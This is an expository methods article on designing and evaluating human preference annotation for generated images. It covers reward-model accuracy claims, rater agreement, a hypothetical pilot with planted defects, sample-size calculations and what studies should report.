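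Wu and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why Human Preference Score v2 predicts 83.3% of HPDv2's test preferences, when two contractors agree with each other 78.1% of the time. It is fairer to compare the model with the 85.0% agreement between one contractor and the average ranking, because the model's score also seems to measure how often it picks the consensus choice. The model's published accuracies for pairs of generators come in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, as they would if each of the 400 prompts had one agreed answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a single person still does slightly better than the model on this comparison.

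The average also hides generator pairs on which the model does much worse than people. For FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, the model matched the consensus choice 51.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The contractors agreed with each other on 61.6% of those comparisons, so they had a shared preference. Neither generator was in the training set. A developer who judges a new generator with an old reward model could have the same problem without seeing any drop in the published average.

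On ImageReward's test set, Wu and colleagues list 65.7% for their model next to 65.3% for two annotators, but the two figures come from different images. The human figure covers a separate set of 40 prompts. The model's figure covers 466 other prompts, with labels that Xu and colleagues took from annotators who agreed better with the researchers. The 0.4-point difference therefore doesn't show whether the model or the annotators did better.

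Kirstain and colleagues call their reward model, PickScore, "superhuman" because it scored 70.5% on the Pick-a-Pic test, where the human guessers scored 68.0%. They explain that this means better than an annotator who doesn't know the user's context, idea or motivation, but the claim is still a little strong. With 500 pairs, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points. The paper's much smaller margin for PickScore, 0.142, reflects variation across three training runs tested on the same pairs. PickScore was also trained on more than half a million choices by users of the same application, which gave it information about their tastes, while the guessers had to rely mainly on their own.

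### Agreement that comes from a shared shortcut

Raters can also agree because they all use the same quick cue. Suppose that in each pair of images, one is glossier and exactly one has a malformed hand, which appears in the glossier image half the time. Raters on one panel glance at the images and choose the glossier one 95% of the time. Raters on another panel look for faults. Each of them finds the malformed hand in 60% of pairs and chooses the other image, and chooses at random in the remaining 40%.

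| | Panel that chooses gloss | Panel that looks for faults |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90.5% | 68% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| One rater chooses the image with good hands | 50% | 80% |
| Majority of nine raters chooses it | 50% | 98% |

The first panel's votes contain no information about hands, and adding raters would not change that, even though the panel scores better on every agreement measure and passes the common alpha threshold of 0.8. A majority vote removes nearly all of the second panel's errors, despite its mediocre agreement scores.

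The contrast matters for the datasets in the first table because three of the projects selected annotators partly by how much they agreed with others. Xu and colleagues turned away candidates who agreed too little with the researchers and the annotators' majority. Zhang and colleagues disqualified people whose trial answers differed strongly from those of most others, and 198 of the 210 went on to the main task. Ma and colleagues required annotators to agree with artists.

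Suppose a member of the fault-finding panel takes such a test among people who choose the glossy image. This candidate chooses the glossy image 80% of the time when the plain one has the bad hand, but only 20% of the time when the glossy one has it. Overall, the candidate matches the majority on half the pairs, the same as someone clicking at random. If the team dismisses both, its agreement figure goes up, but it loses the only rater who was checking the hands along with the careless one. Comparing candidates with a reference panel that has carefully inspected every image would avoid this.

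Something similar seems to happen with a real model, PickScore, whose scores barely tracked the plausibility ratings in RichHF-18K. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that when PickScore disagreed with CLIP-H, a general model that measures how well an image fits a text, PickScore often scored the more attractive image higher, even though that image was sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

The weak link with plausibility has another possible explanation besides shortcuts. Liang and colleagues found that only about 10% of Pick-a-Pic's images were free of artifacts and implausible content. If the clean images were distributed randomly across pairs, 81% of pairs would contain two flawed images and 18% would contain one flawed and one clean image. Users who cared whether hands looked right would often have had to choose between two flawed images, and may then have decided on something else, such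 as lighting.

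## Testing a protocol before collecting at scale

A pilot is a small trial collection that a team runs before paying for the full dataset. *DISRQAD* tested three protocols on 50 images before collecting ratings of 14,000. The 50 images were software-enlarged versions of ten photographs, five of each. In the first protocol, raters picked the better of two versions of the same photograph. In the second, they scored a single version from 1 to 5 with the original in view. The third used a similar scale but hid the original. Each image or pair received at least 20 answers.

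The researchers give no prices, so they argue about cost by counting judgments. Five versions of a photograph make ten pairs, so the comparisons needed at least 2,000 votes, while each kind of rating needed 1,000. With one version from each of the 14 enlargement methods in the final dataset, each photograph would have 91 pairs to compare but only 14 images to rate. The scores from the comparisons were also valid only for comparing versions of the same photograph.

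The researchers therefore used comparisons to choose between the two kinds of rating. They turned the votes into Bradley–Terry scores and, for each photograph, fitted a curve $ax^b + c$ to predict those scores from the average rating $x$. The fit was better on average for ratings made without the original, so the researchers chose that protocol, with at least 13 ratings per image.

They do not report how strongly ratings from the protocols correlate. The 0.983 correlation they give is between the average of 13 ratings and the average of at least 20 for the same images. If the 13 were a subset of the 20, which seems likely, even random ratings would correlate at about 0.8. Ten ratings did about as well as 13 (0.983), and 12 did slightly worse (0.974), so the table gives no particular reason to stop at 13.

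The evidence for the choice of protocol is also weak. A curve with three adjustable parameters can fit five points closely even if the ratings are poor. The comparisons and the ratings ran on different crowdsourcing platforms. The raters who compared images apparently didn't see the original, which would favour the rating protocol that also hid it. *DISRQAD* acknowledges that such a small pilot doesn't show that one kind of rating is better in general, and the painting experts studied by Zhao and colleagues were more consistent when they made comparisons.

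The pilot won't reveal a defect that raters overlook under all three protocols, such as a warped window, because the results will still agree. To find out what raters miss, the team has to know beforehand where the defects are.

### Planting a defect

Suppose a team plans to collect preferences between portraits and wants to know whether its interface lets raters find a malformed hand. It can build pairs in which one image is glossier and also has a defect that the team put there. (The pilot described here is hypothetical, and so are its results.)

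The team generates two portraits, X and Y, from one prompt and checks that both have normal hands. It then makes a glossy copy of each, with warmer light and more saturated colour, and repaints one hand in each copy to add a finger. Half the raters see the flawed, glossy X beside the plain Y, and half see the flawed, glossy Y beside the plain X. If X has a nicer face, that advantage cancels out across the two groups. Using two different portraits also keeps the task realistic, since an extra finger would be unusually easy to spot beside an otherwise identical picture.

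Other planted pairs should have different defects, such as garbled lettering or a strap that merges into a jacket, because a rater who has seen three six-fingered hands in a row will start counting fingers. For the same reason, the team should scatter the planted pairs among ordinary ones.

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) builds pairs this way to test automatic metrics, pairing an image that matches its description with one that looks more typical but is wrong. Annotators checked 900 of these pairs and were told to judge only the match with the description. Their average agreement was 0.68 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure for two raters, but it ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 depending on the annotators. Before the pilot, a few people who know where to look should similarly confirm that each planted defect is visible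 and really is a defect, since crowdworkers often reject flaws that specialists have marked.

The software then assigns each rater at random to one of four conditions: 3 seconds of viewing or free viewing, each with or without zoom. The 3-second limit doesn't apply to answering. All raters should read the prompt on a separate screen first, as the designers in TASTE did, so that reading doesn't use up the 3 seconds.

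People with no time limit may look at the images for less time than a team expects. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people compared generated images with no time limit while a camera tracked their eyes. They took 11 seconds per pair on average, but looked at the image they chose for 2.3 seconds and at the other for 2.1. The researchers had removed pairs with severe artifacts, so there were fewer flaws to find. If people in the pilot's free-viewing condition also look for only 4 or 5 seconds in total, the two time conditions will barely differ. The team could then add a condition with a minimum of 20 seconds, the point where accuracy levelled off in the detection experiment.

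### Separating missed defects from tolerated ones

The main result is how often the flawed image wins in each condition. A win rate of 66% is ambiguous by itself because it combines raters who missed the extra finger with raters who noticed it but didn't mind.

Two additional measurements help. Some pairs should contain a glossy portrait with a normal hand, which gives the share $g$ that glossy portraits win when there is nothing to find. A separate group should see the flawed pairs after someone has pointed out the defect, which gives the share $k$ that flawed portraits win when everybody knows. If the flawed portrait wins a share $f$ in some condition, the share of raters who noticed the defect is roughly

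$$\frac{g-f}{g-k}.$$

With $g$ at 90%, $k$ at 30% and $f$ at 66%, about 40% of raters noticed the defect. The formula assumes that raters mind a defect equally whether they notice it themselves or are told about it. If being told makes them mind it more, $k$ will be too low and the formula will understate how many noticed.

### How many judgments to collect

Suppose the team wants to be able to detect a difference between a condition where the flawed image wins 60% of the time and one where it wins 50%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of independent judgments needed in each condition, or arm, is about

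$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24+0.25)}{0.01} \approx 384,$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 is a reasonable target. Detecting a 5-point difference, 55% against 50%, would take about four times as many.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a similar formula for testing whether a single win rate differs from 50%. For a true rate of 60%, it gives 196 judgments at the same power. Comparing two arms takes about twice as many judgments in each arm, because both shares are uncertain.

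Lee recommends estimating the size of the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, then using that estimate to calculate the full sample size. In one worked example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 judgments implies that the full study needs 731. But the 95% interval around that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, the study would need only 66 judgments, and if it were 50%, there would be no difference to detect. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would change the team's decision.

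Judgments from the same rater aren't independent. Someone who loves saturated colour will favour the flawed image again and again. If each rater gives $m$ answers that correlate at $\rho$, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 answers per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so each arm needs about 760 judgments from 38 raters. With 10 answers per rater, the factor is 1.45, so each arm needs fewer judgments (about 570) but more raters (57).

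Collecting more answers from a few people doesn't solve the problem. If answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, they can't provide more information than 20 independent answers (1/0.05), so even unlimited answers from 19 raters would fall short of 390 independent ones. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives an example in which three annotators rated eight systems on the same 290 items. The differences between systems were significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶) when the analysis treated the ratings as independent. They were not significant (p = 0.76) when it treated the three annotators as a sample from a wider population, because each annotator favoured different systems.

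The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the team should replace it with an estimate from the pilot's first answers. If the correlation were 0.10, each arm would need about 1,130 judgments.

Votes on the same pair are also correlated. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.03 within pairs when people chose between stories. The correlation matters less for comparing arms if they all use the same pairs, since an unusually attractive portrait raises the flawed image's share in every arm. It still affects how far the result generalises, because twenty pairs may include only a few kinds of defect. In simulations with documents, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many items once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. If each rater saw a random 20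 of a hundred planted pairs, each pair would get about eight votes in each arm.

The whole pilot would take 152 raters. If each judges 20 planted pairs and 40 others at 15 seconds a pair, the work comes to 38 hours, or about $460 at $12 an hour. The team would also have to pay the group that is shown where the defects are, the platform's fees and whoever builds the pairs. Even with these costs, the pilot would be cheap compared with the $13,300 in wages for 100,000 pairs at 40 seconds each.

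### Reading time and zoom together

Suppose the pilot produces these results.

| Viewing time | Zoom | Flawed image wins | Raters who noticed (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | No | 78% | 20% |
| 3 seconds | Yes | 75% | 25% |
| Free | No | 66% | 40% |
| Free | Yes | 48% | 70% |

Free viewing lowers the flawed image's share by 12 points without zoom and by 27 points with it. The 15-point difference between those effects is the interaction. A plausible explanation is that zooming takes time, so raters with 3 seconds can hardly use it. The 3-point gap between the first two rows is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

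A team that tested each change separately, starting from 3 seconds of viewing and no zoom, would have seen a 3-point gain from zoom and dropped it. In this example, most of the benefit comes from combining zoom with free viewing.

Other patterns would lead to different decisions. If free viewing helped but zoom made no difference, the default display would already be large enough. If zoom helped even at 3 seconds, the default display would probably be too small, and enlarging it would be simpler than relying on raters to click. If the flawed image won about 78% of the time in all four conditions, the estimated share of raters who noticed the defect would be low everywhere, and the team should try different raters or a question about defects. If $k$ were also near 78%, raters wouldn't mind the defect.

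Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences because they combine the uncertainty of four shares. With 760 judgments per arm, the 95% interval for the interaction between time and zoom runs from about 6 to 24 points. Detecting a 10-point interaction with 80% power would take roughly 1,500 judgments per arm. A statistically insignificant result therefore doesn't establish that time and zoom work independently.

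The scale matters as well. A fall from 90% to 80% is 10 points and a fall from 60% to 40% is 20, which looks like an interaction. In odds, the falls are from 9 to 4 and from 1.5 to 0.67, and both divide the odds by 2.25. The usual statistical model works with the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 Z + \beta_3 TZ + u_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{pair}}.$$

Here $P$ is the chance that the flawed image wins, $T$ is 1 for free viewing, $Z$ is 1 for zoom, and $\beta_3$ is the interaction. The last two terms allow for raters who choose the flawed image more often than average and pairs in which it wins more often than average. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* uses the same two terms in its analysis of votes on stories. Percentage points are easier to interpret when choosing a protocol, and the team should settle on a scale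 before it sees the results.

The team should compare raters by the condition the software assigned them to, even if many of those with zoom never used it. They should also count how many people quit in each condition. If impatient raters leave the free-viewing conditions, those who remain will appear more careful than the raters the team eventually hires.

### Swapped sides, repeated pairs and attention checks

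The pilot can also expose faults in the procedure. When Papadopoulos and colleagues placed images at random, participants chose the left one in 50.1% of 1,800 trials, so the group had no noticeable side preference. Individuals could still have had one. Over 60 trials, a person with no preference may choose left from 37% to 63% of the time by chance.

A more sensitive test is to show each rater a few earlier pairs again near the end of the session, some in the same positions and some swapped. Suppose raters choose the same image again in 90% of unswapped repeats but only 70% of swapped ones. The 20-point gap suggests that they choose by side in about a fifth of the pairs, probably the closest ones. Five repeats are too few to judge one rater, but 38 raters provide 190 per arm.

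Checking one rater's choices for loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, tests consistency without collecting more data. Zhu and colleagues found no loops in TASTE's 3,600 sets of choices, which is surprising given how little the designers agreed with one another. The designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, so the interface may have prevented loops or let designers correct them. Loop checks and repeated comparisons also can't reveal a defect that a rater misses every time, such as a malformed finger, because the rater's choices can still be consistent.

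An attention check should have an obvious answer, such as a portrait that matches the prompt beside a picture of only a teapot. Raters must be able to pass it in 3 seconds without zoom, or the team will exclude more people from the harder conditions and undo the random assignment. The planted defects shouldn't serve as attention checks. If the team removes everyone who misses the extra finger, the flawed image will win less often and the protocol will look better than it is.

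Pilots have also exposed problems with wording and recruitment. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers rated 100 generated images and 100 real photographs. With standard labels and a general question about quality, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.18. Asking instead whether the image looked AI-generated or real raised alpha to 0.39. More specific labels for how well the image matched its caption raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.26.

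The researchers then varied who could take part.

| Requirement, besides being an adult | Median time | Alpha for realism | Average for generated images | Average for real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience on the platform | 12 seconds | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience and an English-speaking country | 16 seconds | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Both, plus a short skills test | 20 seconds | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
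| The platform's "Master" status | 25 seconds | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The lead of real photographs over generated images grew from about 1 point in the first row to nearly 2 in the last, although the images and question were the same. The stricter groups also took longer, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase came from better raters and how much from more careful looking.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing whether people notice altered photographs, criticises this protocol for not checking whether raters paid attention or understood the instructions. It adds a comprehension check and a five-image colour-blindness test, and still pays people who fail the colour test. A colour-vision test would also make sense in a pilot where gloss depends partly on saturation.

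### What to report

Otani and colleagues also surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, most of them published between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included human evaluation. All 20 included the question raters were asked, but only four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported agreement between raters.

Their proposed template covers the number of prompts, raters and ratings per item, the generators, the scale and criteria, the platform, rater requirements, pay, instructions, a screenshot of the interface, and agreement. A sample paragraph adds the median time per task and the implied hourly wage. The template has no entries for on-screen image size, allowed viewing time or zoom, although readers may be able to infer some of this from the screenshot.

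The table adds these details to the list and shows which items on the full list three studies from 2026 report. "No" means the description of the procedure omits the detail.

| Detail | Papers in the 2023 survey (of 20) | Zhu and colleagues | *DISRQAD* | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images or prompts | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of raters | 11 | 10 | More than 80 | 30 |
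| Judgments per item | 4 | 5 | At least 13 | At least 10 |
| Instructions | 5 | Yes | Answer labels only | Yes |
| Rater requirements | 2 | Yes | Training and control items | Yes |
| Pay | 3 | About $90 an hour | No | $20 each |
| Agreement between raters | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Display size | Not counted | No | No | Monitor size and viewing distance |
| Viewing time | Not counted | No limit | No | No limit, 11 seconds on average |
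| Zoom | Not counted | Yes | No | No |
| Left-right placement | Not counted | No | Single images | Random |

Reporting of the basic counts has clearly improved, but display conditions are still reported inconsistently. These three studies aren't a representative sample, and a larger review of text generation papers is less encouraging. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details, counting any mention as reported. The median paper reported seven. Pay appeared in 29% of papers and data filtering in 6%, and no paper had used a power calculation to choose its sample size.

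A report of annotator agreement should state the formula used and how ties were treated. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of images. When two annotators had both picked an image, they agreed 83.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, with ties counted as a third answer, was 0.49. Reporting both figures lets readers see how much the ties matter. The study's 95% intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they don't account for the chance that three other annotators would have chosen differently.

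Repeating an evaluation with a different response format tests whether the result depends on that format. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), 15 annotators compared images with a tie option, and the researchers then repeated the evaluation on the same pairs without one. They also state that the study's documentation doesn't specify the pay rate or the ethics approval.

A dataset's description should also report the conditions tested in the pilot, the number of raters in each, which raters were excluded and why, and how often raters chose the flawed image. The planted pairs are worth publishing with the votes and anonymous rater codes, so that another team can run the same pairs through its own interface and compare the results.
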